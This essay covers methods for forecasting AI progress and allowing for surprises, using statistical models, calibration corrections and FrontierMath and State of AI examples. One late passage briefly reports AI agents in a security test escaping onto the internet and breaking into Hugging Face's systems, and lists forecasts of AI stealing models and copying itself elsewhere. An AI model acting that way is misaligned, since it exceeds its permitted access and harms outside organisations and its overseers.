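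Even perfectly calibrated forecasters would sometimes be surprised. About five in every hundred events they gave a 5% chance should happen, and a journalist who wrote only about those five could make the forecasters look incompetent.

Bad luck explains much of the AI Digest survey's record, because the intervals contained the outcomes about as often as they should have. It explains much less of the record of Katja Grace's 2022 survey of AI experts. If the experts were calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones would eventually arrive before the dates to which they gave a 10% chance. By 2023, eight already had. If the milestones were independent, the chance of eight or more would be about 1%. They weren't, since ChatGPT reached five of them at once, so the true chance is higher. But bad luck can't explain the experts' misses on those of the eight that had already happened when they answered.

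### What evidence would separate the explanations?

Researchers would need a complete set of forecasts, chosen before anyone knew the results. Each explanation would leave a different pattern in it.

| Explanation | What the results would look like |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | Outsiders mostly miss results that companies already had, and company staff don't |
| Thresholds | Use or revenue jumps while error rates fall steadily |
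| Unasked questions | Many of the year's biggest events match no question from January |
| Narrow ranges | Outcomes often fall outside the ranges, both above and below |
| Expecting no change | Outcomes fall outside mostly on the side of more change |
| Chance | Events given 5% happen about 5% of the time |

Testing whether secrecy explains the surprises would require companies to record when they first obtained each result, and to let staff make sealed forecasts on the same questions as outsiders. The companies might agree to unseal the forecasts a year later, when the information was no longer sensitive. To test whether surprises escape because the surveys never ask about them, researchers could have people who had not seen the January surveys list the year's most important AI events in December, then count how many had a matching question.

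An experiment like the fault-tree study would be easier still. Organisers could randomly give half of their respondents a short list of possible surprises and the other half a long one, each with a line for "something else". If the short-list group assigned too little probability to that line, the organisers would know within a day that the problem affects AI forecasters, without waiting for any outcome.

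Checking whether events given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time takes much longer. Telling a true rate of 5% from one of 10% with reasonable confidence requires about 150 independent forecasts. If the correlation between questions is 0.13, as in the example of fast and slow years, 150 questions from a single year provide only about as much information as seven independent ones, so researchers would need roughly twenty years of surveys. If the correlation is 0.02, they would need about four years.

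## How can a forecast leave room for events nobody has named?

A forecaster can ask about broad classes of event, estimate how often surprises happen, and widen the ranges on numerical forecasts. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing what to count is harder and often changes the answer more than the choice of method does.

### Forecasting the class instead of the instance

At the start of 2025, a forecaster should have given a low probability to "OpenAI's Sora will top the App Store" but a much higher one to "Some company will release a new AI app that tops the App Store", because many companies could have made the second statement true with many kinds of product. To use invented numbers, if ten companies each had an independent 3% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. A forecaster who asked the broad question could have recorded a sensible probability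 without ever thinking of a video app.

Broad classes of events also have more history to learn from. In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Goodwin and Wright point out that the number of terrorist attacks of any kind in a year is easier to predict than the number of kidnappings by terrorists in a week. People tend to ignore this history and treat each case as unique. In a study Goodwin and Wright cite, more than 80% of entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or better, though only about a third of new businesses survive.

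The same reasoning applies to wild cards. According to *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning* (2023), each one is improbable, but as a group they happen more often than people realize. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes some of them as "almost bound to happen, even if we cannot say what these are".

A class can also be too broad. "Something in AI will surprise people in 2027" is nearly certain but useless. A good rule is to group events that would lead the reader to do the same thing. For example, a teacher who sets essays might ask whether any free tool, from any company, will start writing essays that the school can't identify as AI-written.

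In 2020, Metaculus ran a class-level question about the State of AI Report, *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true*. The median forecast among 31 forecasters was four of the eight predictions, and five were judged true. Seven of the fourteen predictions in the two earlier editions had come true, so applying that rate would also have given four, without requiring an opinion on any individual prediction.

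### Estimating the rate of surprises

To estimate how often surprises happen, a forecaster first has to define one. One possibility is "an AI release or result that the previous year's forecasts gave less than a 10% chance or did not cover, and that made the front page of two named newspapers within a week". The forecaster then counts the cases in a fixed period.

An illustrative count for the four years from 1 December 2022 to 30 November 2026 includes six surprises: the Sora preview, o3, DeepSeek-R1, the Sora app, Claude Mythos Preview, and the mathematical results of autumn 2026 (counted together as one). Nobody has checked these cases against a strict definition of a surprise, and DeepSeek-R1 is debatable because the State of AI Report had predicted an open model of that quality.

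Six cases in four years is an average of 1.5 a year. If surprises arrive independently at a constant average rate λ, their number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of a year without any is e^(−λ). With λ = 1.5, that is 22%, so the chance of at least one surprise is 78%.

But six cases can't pin the rate down. Statisticians handle this by putting a probability distribution on the rate itself, usually a gamma distribution, because the arithmetic then stays simple. They need a starting distribution, called a prior, and a common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which has almost the same effect as adding half an event to the count. After k surprises in t years, the rate has a gamma distribution with shape k + ½ and rate parameter t. Averaging over all the possible rates gives

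chance of at least one next year = 1 − (t / (t + 1))^(k + ½) = 1 − (4/5)^6.5 ≈ 0.77

Using the gamma distribution hardly changes the 78% estimate, but it matters more when the count is low. After four years with no surprises, the simple rate would give a 0% chance of one next year, while the gamma formula gives 11%. The gamma distribution also shows how uncertain the true rate is after only six cases, with a 90% interval of 0.7 to 2.8 surprises a year.

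The definition makes a much bigger difference.

| What counts as a surprise | Cases in four years | Chance of at least one next year |
|---|---|---|
| A product that far more people used than expected | 1 (the Sora app) | 28% |
| The same, with the four years starting one day earlier | 2 (adds ChatGPT) | 43% |
| An unexpected ability, with the mathematics counted once | 4 | 63% |
| All six cases | 6 | 77% |
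| All six, with the three mathematical results counted separately | 8 | 85% |

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so moving the start of the period by a day raises the estimated chance of a surprise hit product from 28% to 43%. A forecaster should therefore choose the dates before looking at the cases and avoid starting the period at a famous event.

The rate may also be rising. Counting years from December to November, the six cases fell 0, 1, 3 and 2. If the rate doubles every year, the past four years had 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of next year's rate, which together are worth only 0.94 of a year like the next one. Putting 0.94 in place of t gives

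1 − (0.94 / 1.94)^6.5 ≈ 0.99

and an expected total of about seven surprises. The counts fit doubling about three times as well as they fit a constant rate, which is weak evidence. Someone who began with even odds on the two would end at three to one for doubling, and would put the chance of a surprise next year at about 93%. Some of the apparent rise could also come from the way people collect cases, because recent surprises are easier to remember and more people now publish forecasts that can turn out wrong.

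The model also wrongly treats surprises as independent, when they tend to bunch in fast years. Its definition of a surprise depends on what people forecast, and forecasters learn from past surprises. After the Navier–Stokes solution, a second AI proof of a famous conjecture was less surprising than the first, so the rate of surprises could fall even while AI progressed faster than ever.

### How likely is a new kind of surprise?

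Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked on a related problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. After seeing some number of items, how likely is it that the next one will be of a kind not seen before? Their estimate is

chance of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all observations

As a small example, six of the nine surprises sorted by kind in an earlier section were about capability, and there was one each about timing, maker and adoption. Three kinds appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is about 3/9, or 33%.

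The kinds seen only once help estimate how often a new kind will appear. Three of the nine cases are the only ones of their kind, so if one of the nine is removed at random, there is a three-in-nine chance that the remaining eight contain nothing like it. If the tenth case is drawn in the same way as the others, it should be new about as often. This estimate seems reasonable here, because none of the nine cases was about how long a product lasted, so Sora's closure would have been a fifth kind.

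If a third of surprises are of a kind not seen before, the Poisson model gives about a 41% chance of at least one such surprise next year. That figure is very rough, because one more case can change the estimated share a lot. If the next surprise were another delayed product, only two of the ten cases would be the sole example of their kind, and the share would fall from 33% to 20%.

The estimate also depends on how finely the forecaster sorts the cases. Splitting capability into mathematics, test scores and hacking gives four kinds seen only once, which makes the estimate 44%. If every case counts as its own kind, the estimate is 100%. A forecaster can get almost any answer this way, so somebody who doesn't know what the estimate is for should choose the categories.

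Good and Turing's method assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This is roughly true when a biologist catches butterflies in the same forest every week, because any species not yet caught was there all along. But AI keeps producing kinds of event that were impossible a few years earlier, such as a program breaking into a company's computers while taking a test. No count of surprises up to 2022 could have included such an event, so the method probably underestimates the chance of a new kind of event when the technology is changing quickly.

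The estimate can fail even when the distribution is fixed. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) cites a proof that the estimate's error, relative to the true value, may not shrink to zero as observations accumulate. This relative error does shrink to zero if the probabilities of rarer and rarer kinds fall roughly as a power law, but nobody knows whether AI surprises follow that pattern.

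### Mixing two forecasts of a number

Numerical forecasts need a different approach, because a surprise is a value far from the expected one. A single bell curve usually gives such values far too low a probability. Goodwin and Wright give the example of the October 1987 stock market crash. Under the bell curve common in financial models, a fall that large would not be expected even once in billions of lifetimes of the universe.

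A mixture distribution avoids this by combining a forecast for a world where the trend continues with a forecast for a world where it breaks. Suppose a company has annualized revenue of $10 billion, which has been tripling every year. If the trend continues, next year's median is $30 billion, with a 90% interval of $20 to $45 billion. If it breaks, the forecaster has much less idea what will happen, and gives a median of $20 billion and an interval of $5 to $80 billion. Both forecasts are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, where halving and doubling are equally large changes. The forecaster gives the trend an 80% chance of continuing, so

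probability of any range = 0.8 × (its probability if the trend continues) + 0.2 × (its probability if the trend breaks)

| | Trend only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $30 billion | $29 billion |
| 90% interval | $20–45 billion | $11–48 billion |
| Value with a 1% chance of being exceeded | $53 billion | $80 billion |
| Chance of more than $60 billion | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Chance that revenue falls | 0.0004% | 4.1% |

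Allowing for a break barely moves the median, so someone who wants only a single number can almost ignore the chance of one. But the tails change a lot, and the chance that revenue will fall rises from less than one in 200,000 to about one in 25.

Allowing for a break also risks little under the log score. With 80% of the weight on the trend, the mixture always gives the true value at least 0.8 times the probability density that the trend forecast alone would give it, so it can score at most −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits, worse. If revenue stays at $10 billion, the mixture scores almost ten bits better than the trend alone.

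Forecasters have to judge how much weight to give a break, but they can inform that judgment by counting how often one-year extrapolations of similar quantities have gone badly wrong. The "break" curve also needs to cover outcomes both above and below the trend. Respondents to the survey for 2025 forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified and too low a score on Cybench. Revenue can also break in either direction. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer, according to *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026). A forecaster who in January expected it to triple during the year, and whose "break" curve covered only disappointments, would have put too little probability on higher revenue.

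For a test score capped at 100%, it is better to apply the mixture to the odds, because otherwise the upper tail will include scores above the cap.

### Wild-card lists, premortems and early-warning signs

The judgmental methods try to help people think of events they would otherwise miss. There is some evidence that they do, but little evidence that they make forecasts more accurate.

The EU-funded iKnow project made one of the larger wild-card lists. It developed 44 possible futures, including severe flooding across Europe and the loss of the internet, according to CORDIS's *Preparing for the unknown*. A list like this can reduce the problem in the fault-tree experiments, where people underestimated whatever the diagram left out. It also lets a panel check its estimates for consistency. A panel that gives each of 44 wild cards a 5% chance of happening next year expects about two of them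 to happen, and should check whether about two a year have happened in the past.

But people seldom treat wild-card lists as forecasts. According to CORDIS's description of the project, most futurists use wild cards "to wake up their audiences" and then don't follow through, because little of the method is formal or repeatable. Nobody seems to have tested whether listing wild cards improves later forecasts.

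More researchers have studied the premortem. Team members imagine that their plan has already failed, and each writes down every reason they can think of. They then pool the reasons and use them to strengthen the plan. A forecaster can likewise imagine that it is next December and the forecast was badly wrong, then write down the possible reasons.

The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularized the premortem, cited a 1989 experiment as showing that it made people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, points out that people in the experiment gave about 30% more reasons, and that the researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. In a 2016 study that did assess quality, 101 experienced managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Judges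 found more creative and plausible risks in the premortem teams' lists than in the brainstorming teams' lists. The premortem teams also identified more of the damaging surprises that had occurred in the real project.

That is the best evidence that a premortem can bring unnamed events to mind. But people who find a risk may still give it the wrong probability, and the studies that measured forecasts were less encouraging. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked American lawyers with a case due for trial within six to twelve months how likely they were to reach their minimum goal. They randomly assigned some of the lawyers to first list reasons why they might fail. When 481 of the cases had ended, the lawyers were overconfident overall, and those who had listed reasons were no better calibrated than the others. The exercise was close to a premortem,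 except that the lawyers imagined they might fail rather than that they already had, and they were forecasting real cases up to a year ahead.

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran four studies with 2,345 people who predicted basketball and American football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made people less confident, especially compared with imagining success, and made them blame more of their imagined failures on luck, the weather and other things outside their control. People who did a premortem were no more likely to act on it, for instance by doing research or changing their prediction.

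Lowering a forecaster's confidence improves a forecast only if the forecaster was overconfident. The superforecasters were overconfident in most of the low probabilities they gave for AI progress, so a premortem might have helped by making them less certain. It might also have made the AI Digest respondents' intervals too wide, since these were about right on average.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on four language models from 2024, using a hundred questions and 38 sets of instructions. Asking for a premortem improved the Brier score by 0.008 and asking for a base rate first improved it by 0.011, but neither gain was statistically significant. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning made the score significantly worse, by 0.03. These results are weak evidence of how a current system would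 do on year-ahead forecasts, because most of the questions were only days or weeks from being settled and today's models are far more capable.

Other kinds of help have better evidence. In an experiment in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), people who had about half an hour of training made forecasts 0.56 standard deviations more accurate than people who had read popular articles on forecasting. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), people gave a probability, worked through its parts separately, and could then revise it. Those who revised improved their Brier scores by about 0.05, but 69% didn't revise, and those who did may have had the most room to improve.

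Early-warning signs, which foresight researchers call weak signals, are small developments that might come before a large one. One such sign for the Sora app was the feed of users' videos on OpenAI's website. Forecasters who use these signs have to decide in advance what to look for and how far each sign should move the probability. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the sign appears before 80% of such events. Seeing the sign should raise the forecast to 31% if it also appears in 20% of cases where no event follows, but only to 13% if it appears in 60% of them.

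Forecasters rarely know that last number, because people look for signs after a surprise and not after an uneventful year. Many companies, for example, put a feed of users' work on their websites and never launch a social network. A year-ahead forecast also has to be made in January, so a sign that appears in August helps only forecasters who are allowed to update their forecasts.

### The State of AI Report's forecasts for 2027

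Seven of the State of AI Report's nine open forecasts are about AI acting on its own: buying things, trading shares, cancelling subscriptions, learning on the job, running research, stealing a model, and copying itself to another computer. The other two are "AGI 2027" and a forecast that American AI companies will launch products to defend against AI-driven cyberattacks.

The nine forecasts on the new list carry only four of the editors' topic labels: research, safety, policy and industry. Of the 69 forecasts in earlier editions, 29 were on other topics, mainly hardware, geopolitics, media and investment. None of the nine is about chips, China, video, drug discovery, company finances or the end of an existing product, so another launch or closure like Sora's would not count for or against them.

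Recent news seems to have shaped the list. Three of its nine forecasts have the safety label, compared with only four of the earlier 69. In 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's security tests escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, Benaich writes, the safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests, and it had to use a Chinese open model. This probably explains why Benaich then predicted cyberdefense products. The editors may well be right that such events have become more likely, but Goodwin and Wright warn that people assign high probabilities to recent, vivid events.

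Several of the nine are also narrower than they need to be. Each of these could be the basis of a class-level question.

| Forecast | Broader version |
|---|---|
| Visa or Mastercard sets a dispute rule for AI agents' purchases | Any large payment company or regulator decides who pays when an AI agent buys the wrong thing |
| An AI-led cyberattack steals a leading closed model | Anybody, human or AI, steals or leaks a leading closed model |
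| A US regulator or exchange blames retail AI agents for an abnormal stock move | A regulator in any large economy blames AI for an abnormal market move |
| A US state makes businesses accept cancellations from consumers' AI agents | Any national or state government does so |

Broader questions still leave out events the editors didn't think of. A reader could allow for these by adding a catch-all tenth line, such as "at least one major surprise that none of the nine describes".

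Earlier editions of Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* give some idea of how likely an unnamed event is. In the four years before the 2026 edition came out on 8 October, there were about seven major surprises: ChatGPT, the Sora preview, o3, DeepSeek-R1, the Sora app, Mythos Preview and the Navier–Stokes solution. The latest edition at the time had clearly predicted only one of them, an open model as good as DeepSeek-R1. A forecast that AI agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery arguably covered the Navier–Stokes solution too. With the remaining five or six surprises in four years, the Poisson model gives a 71 to 77% chance of at least one more in the coming year. On the day of publication, it would have been reasonable to add a catch-all forecast of about 75% for such events.

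It would have come true eighteen days later, when OpenAI released the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and none of the nine forecasts describes either result. One success doesn't show that 75% was right. In early December, a reader who counts the autumn's mathematical results as one surprise would get about 65% for the remaining ten months, or more if the rate is rising.

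This catch-all doesn't lower the probabilities of the other nine lines, because several of them could come true in the same year. At the editors' usual hit rate, about four should. If the question were instead which event will be the year's biggest AI story, only one answer could be right, so any probability given to "something else" would have to come from the named events. The lists missed the biggest surprise in roughly three of the four years. With so few years, it is sensible to add half a case to both the hits and the misses, which gives "something else" a probability of (3 + ½) / (4 + 1), or 70%.

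### What can anybody do with a catch-all?

A 75% chance of "something else" is too vague to help a company decide what to build or a government decide what to regulate. It is also hard to prove wrong, and a forecaster could use it to take credit for every surprise. Strictly defining beforehand what counts as "something else" deals with that problem, but doesn't make the forecast more useful for these decisions.

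Goodwin and Wright argue that people can protect themselves against bad surprises, and stay able to benefit from good ones, without knowing what they will be. A town with a reliable probability of an earthquake, even a very low one, can decide how much to spend on protection without knowing the date. Suppose a small film studio can save $10,000 by signing a three-year contract with one AI video company instead of paying month by month, but will lose $60,000 if some surprise makes that company's product useless or unavailable. The long contract is a bad deal if the chance of such a surprise is above one in six, whether the cause is a closure, a lawsuit or a much better rival.

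The studio can't use the 75%, though, because most AI surprises wouldn't affect its contract. It needs a narrower catch-all for any event that would stop it from using the product. In June 2026 a US export directive barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic suspended both for everybody until the start of July. A customer who had considered in January whether the US government would bar foreigners from using Claude would probably have put the chance near zero. Asking more broadly whether its main AI supplier would be unavailable for more than a day, for any reason, would have given the customer cause to keep a second supplier ready.

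## How should forecasts be corrected after a surprise or a bad year?

After a surprise, a forecaster should ask how much more likely the event was if AI is progressing faster than they had thought. After a bad year, they should usually correct for only part of the error, because the AI questions in a single year largely test the same thing. Correcting for all of it can make the next year's forecasts worse than making no correction.

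### Bayes' rule

Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether AI progress is fast or slow, and then something surprising happens. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds of fast progress afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the event if progress is fast / chance of the event if progress is slow)

The fraction in brackets is the Bayes factor. A forecaster who gave fast progress a 30% chance started with odds of 0.43. If an event has a 20% chance when progress is fast and a 5% chance when it is slow, the Bayes factor is 4. Seeing that event raises the odds to 1.71, or a 63% chance of fast progress.

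How far a surprise should move a forecast depends only on the ratio between the event's probability if AI progress is fast and its probability if progress is slow. An event that had a 1% chance in both cases carries 6.6 bits of surprise, but the ratio is 1, so the forecast should stay where it was. The Sora app's success may have been close to this, since it depended on what millions of people found amusing one autumn, which would have been hard to guess however fast AI was progressing.

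The factor is easy to get wrong in two ways. Hindsight makes an event look almost inevitable on whichever view it supports, so it helps to estimate the event's chance under each view before reading other people's explanations. The second mistake is to count the same evidence several times. A release, its press coverage and the fall in a rival's share price are mostly one piece of evidence, but somebody who applied a factor of 4 for each would go from 30% to 96%.

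### Why a demonstration is weaker evidence than a product

A company chooses what to show in a demonstration. Suppose a weak video model makes an excellent clip 2% of the time and a strong one does so 50% of the time. If the company makes 1,000 clips and shows the best ten, all ten will almost certainly be excellent with either model, so the Bayes factor for the strong model over the weak one is about 1. If a customer makes one clip with the released product and it is excellent, the factor is 50/2, or 25.

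The demonstration still proves that the model can sometimes do the task, which matters if people had thought it impossible, but it is very weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. The traders who put the chance of realistic animal movement at 93% after the Sora preview seem to have missed this difference.

Test scores that companies report for their own models have a similar problem. OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when it could run code. Epoch AI measured 11% for the same model, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, given it more computing power, or tested it on a different set of problems (180 instead of 290).

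The gap was smaller for the full o3 model (24% against 18.7%). Binksmith and colleagues had marked the 24% as unconfirmed in their survey materials, because they could only guess whether the run's cost was within their rules. Respondents could have started from a lower figure for that reason.

Released products can understate what a company's AI can do. Companies often limit them to save money or avoid harm, as OpenAI did when it cut Sora's maximum clip length from a minute to 20 seconds.

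### The FrontierMath extrapolation

A forecaster at the end of 2025 who wanted to predict the best FrontierMath score a year later could sensibly extend the trend in the score's log odds. This method assumes that the odds grow by the same factor every year, and it keeps the forecast from exceeding 100%.

Todd regrets not fully appreciating sooner that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had corrected this by the end of 2025 and thinks his forecasts have been more accurate since, though several are still open.

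The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, which is odds of 0.686. If the trend starts from o3's 24% (odds of 0.316), the odds grew 2.17-fold in a year. Another year of that gives

0.686 × 2.17 ≈ 1.49, or 60%

If the trend starts from 2%, the record just before o3, the odds grew 33.6-fold, and another year gives

0.686 × 33.6 ≈ 23, or 96%

Both forecasts use the same method and the same final score. Their starting dates are just a few weeks apart, but only one forecast includes the jump that o3 made.

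Todd gives the best score as 94% by September 2026, but the test had changed by then, so that score doesn't by itself show that the forecaster should have counted the jump. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers run from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and the fourth is research-level mathematics. All the scores above appear to be for Tiers 1 to 3. (The 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is for Tier 4.) In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version of 12 June fixed 123 of the 300 problems in those tiers and removed five, which together make up 43%.

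The 24% and 40.7% are scores on the old version, and the 94% is a score on the corrected one. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. If between a third and 43% of the problems were faulty, and no model could score on those, then 40.7% of all the problems is between 61% and 71% of the sound ones. The last two columns of the table extend the trend from 2024 and 2025 scores converted in this way.

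| Starting score, December 2024 | Growth in odds during 2025 | Forecast for end of 2026, old version | Corrected, if a third were faulty | Corrected, if 43% were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 34-fold | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| 18.7% (o3, measured by Epoch AI) | 3.0-fold | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| 24% (o3, reported by OpenAI) | 2.2-fold | 60% | 81% | 89% |

On the corrected test, even the trend without the jump points to a score above 80%. On the old version, a model that could solve 94% of the sound problems would have scored only 54 to 63%, so the 60% forecast might have been almost exactly right and the 96% forecast impossible to reach. The last record Epoch AI reported on the old version, in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, was 50%. Todd's own forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was too low on either version.

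The errors in the test also cast doubt on some of the lessons people drew from 2025. Epoch AI's reviewer had based his forecast of 75% for that year partly on the problems' difficulty levels, with about a quarter at undergraduate level and half at graduate level. He later concluded that these levels were a poor guide to what AI could solve, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. He may have been right, but if the models were solving 61 to 71% of the problems without errors, his original view of their ability was much closer than it seemed.

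Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists an October 2025 article whose headline was that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of models at the time. Those models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Some of the others were probably impossible for anybody to solve.

One benchmark isn't enough to decide whether forecasts of future progress should count past jumps. On SWE-bench Verified, the odds of solving a task doubled within weeks with o3's reported score, but grew only 1.7-fold over the following year. Anyone who expected another such jump would have forecast too high a score.

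It is more useful to treat the two forecasts as applying to different kinds of year. The o3 announcement multiplied the FrontierMath odds by 15.5, and 2.17 × 15.5 is 33.6. So 60% is the forecast for a year without another jump of that size, and 96% is the forecast for a year with one. A forecaster who thought the two kinds of year about equally likely should have given a range from below 60% to above 96%. That is uncomfortably wide for a year-ahead forecast, but giving either number alone would have left out the main uncertainty, which was whether another such jump would happen.

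### Calibration curves and Platt scaling

A forecaster with many resolved questions can look for errors that recur. A calibration curve plots stated probabilities along the bottom and the share of events that happened up the side. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. Suppose a forecaster gave forty events a 90% chance and thirty happened, and gave another forty a 10% chance and ten happened. The curve then rises from 25% to 75% instead of from 10% to 90%, and this flatter slope indicates overconfidence.

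Platt scaling corrects forecasts by a straight-line adjustment of their log odds:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

A slope b below 1 moves probabilities towards 50%, and a slope above 1 moves them towards 0% or 100%. The constant a moves every probability in the same direction. A computer finds the a and b that would have given the best log score on past questions. For the overconfident forecaster above, a is 0 and b is 0.5, which means taking the square root of the odds. A stated 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

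| Stated probability | Corrected with b = 0.5 | Corrected with b = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 67% |
| 80% | 67% | 91% |
| 90% | 75% | 98% |
| 97% | 85% | 99.7% |

If 75% of the events given a 90% chance continue to happen, correcting those forecasts to 75% improves their average Brier score from 0.21 to 0.1875. A slope above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, which suits forecasters who hedge too much, as AI systems often have, but makes any forecast on the wrong side of 50% worse.

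Metaculus tried Platt scaling on forecasts that AI systems had made in its tournaments in the first half of 2025. It improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. The gains were statistically significant but small, and they were for AI systems' forecasts on subjects such as elections, economics and sport, not people's forecasts about AI. A person who makes ten predictions about AI each January would also take much longer to collect enough results to estimate a and b than a program that answers hundreds of questions each quarter.

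Capping forecasts is a simpler safeguard. A forecaster who never goes below 2% or above 98% can't lose more than 5.6 bits on any question. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, 47% of the people behind the top fifteen programs used a cap, compared with 29% of the lower half of the prize winners. The better programs may have differed in other ways too.

Forecasters can correct overly narrow intervals by widening them. If only 24 of a forecaster's last forty 80% intervals contained the outcome, and the errors follow a bell curve, the intervals should have been about 1.5 times as wide. The AI Digest respondents, with average coverage of 77%, would have needed intervals only about 7% wider. For a quantity such as revenue, the forecaster should widen the interval on a logarithmic scale.

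Widening the intervals doesn't help much if the misses are all on the same side, because then the whole interval is in the wrong place. A single outcome is also too little to go on. The low coverage on revenue in the AI Digest survey is very weak evidence of how wide next year's revenue intervals should be, because all 111 intervals were for the same number.

Some forecasting errors can be avoided without statistical corrections. Epoch AI noticed that some respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, although the survey's background material implied that this was about the highest possible score. Those respondents could have avoided the mistake by averaging seven numbers.

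### Averaging forecasts

Averaging several people's probabilities is one of the most reliable ways to improve a forecast, and for the Brier score there is an exact reason:

Brier score of the average = average Brier score − spread of the forecasts

Here the spread is the average squared distance of the individual forecasts from their mean. If three people say 20%, 40% and 60% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16, an average of 0.387. The averaged forecast of 40% scores 0.36, which is 0.387 minus the spread of 0.027. The averaged forecast can therefore never score worse than the group's members do on average, and it helps more when they disagree more.

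Averaging forecasts reduces only the errors that forecasters don't share. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred forecasts reduces the typical error by about 29%, and averaging a million reduces it by about the same amount. The AI Digest respondents had all read the same outdated revenue figure, so adding a thousand more who had read it would still have left the average too low.

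Shared information also affects how confident the combined forecast should be. Suppose two people each start at 50% and each find evidence that raises their forecast to 75%, which triples the odds from 1:1 to 3:1. If they found different evidence, the combined odds should triple twice, to 9:1, or 90%. If they read the same article, the combined forecast should stay at 75%. Some forecasting groups push their averages towards 0% or 100% to account for members having different evidence. AI forecasters mostly read the same announcements, so they should be careful about doing this.

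### Training and updating

The Good Judgment Project competed in a US intelligence forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a training course that took less than an hour and covered base rates, averaging and common biases. In each of the four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than those of untrained ones. On a score of 0.20, that is an improvement of 0.012 to 0.022, about as much as Metaculus gained from Platt scaling.

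This is strong evidence because the training was randomly assigned. But the questions were about geopolitics, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with year-ahead questions about AI. A course for AI forecasters should probably also teach them to check whether a base rate is rising and how old their starting figures are.

The project's most accurate forecasters also tended to update often and in small steps. This isn't a fair test of updating, because people who check their forecasts every week are likely to be more diligent generally. There is still a good reason to revise on fixed dates as well as after big news. Suppose a major surprise has a 30% chance in any month if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. A month with a surprise triples the odds of fast progress, while a quiet month multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, so it takes between four and five quiet months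 to cancel one surprise. Someone who revises only after surprises misses this correction and gradually comes to expect too much.

Forecasts with deadlines need a similar adjustment. Suppose an event had a 60% chance of happening during the year, with the same chance each day until it happened. If it hasn't happened by 1 October, the chance that it will happen by the end of the year is down to about 20%. Todd and everyone else should still be scored on the forecasts they made at the start, with later revisions kept separately. A surprise that no question covered is also a reason to raise next year's catch-all probability.

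### How much of last year's error to correct

Suppose a forecaster's ten AI predictions were on average 12 points too low last year. It is tempting to add 12 points to everything this year. But the error has three parts:

average error = lasting bias + that year's luck + luck on individual questions

Only the lasting bias in the forecasts will carry over to next year. A fast year pushes many results up together, so asking more questions doesn't average out that kind of luck.

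Some of this shared movement comes from the models. Epoch AI found that scores on the survey's five benchmarks were quite correlated, perhaps because one underlying ability drives them all. The correlation is loose enough that results still differ by subject. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on an index that combines many tests. GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall, but trails it 164 to 167 on software.

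To see how much to correct, suppose the lasting bias is typically about 10 points in either direction, the year's luck is also about 10, and luck on a single question is about 20. The errors of two questions in the same year then have a correlation of 0.2, and ten questions are worth about 3.6 independent ones. The best share of the error to correct is

10² / (10² + 10² + 20²/10) = 100/240 ≈ 42%

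So the forecaster should add about 5 points, not 12.

| Correction | Typical bias left next year |
|---|---|
| None | 10 points |
| 42% of last year's error | 7.6 points |
| All of last year's error | 11.8 points |

With these numbers, correcting the full error is worse than correcting none of it, because a full correction treats a fast year as a permanent fault in the forecaster. Adding questions from the same year hardly helps, since even a thousand would justify correcting only half of the error. Ten questions a year for five years would justify correcting 78%.

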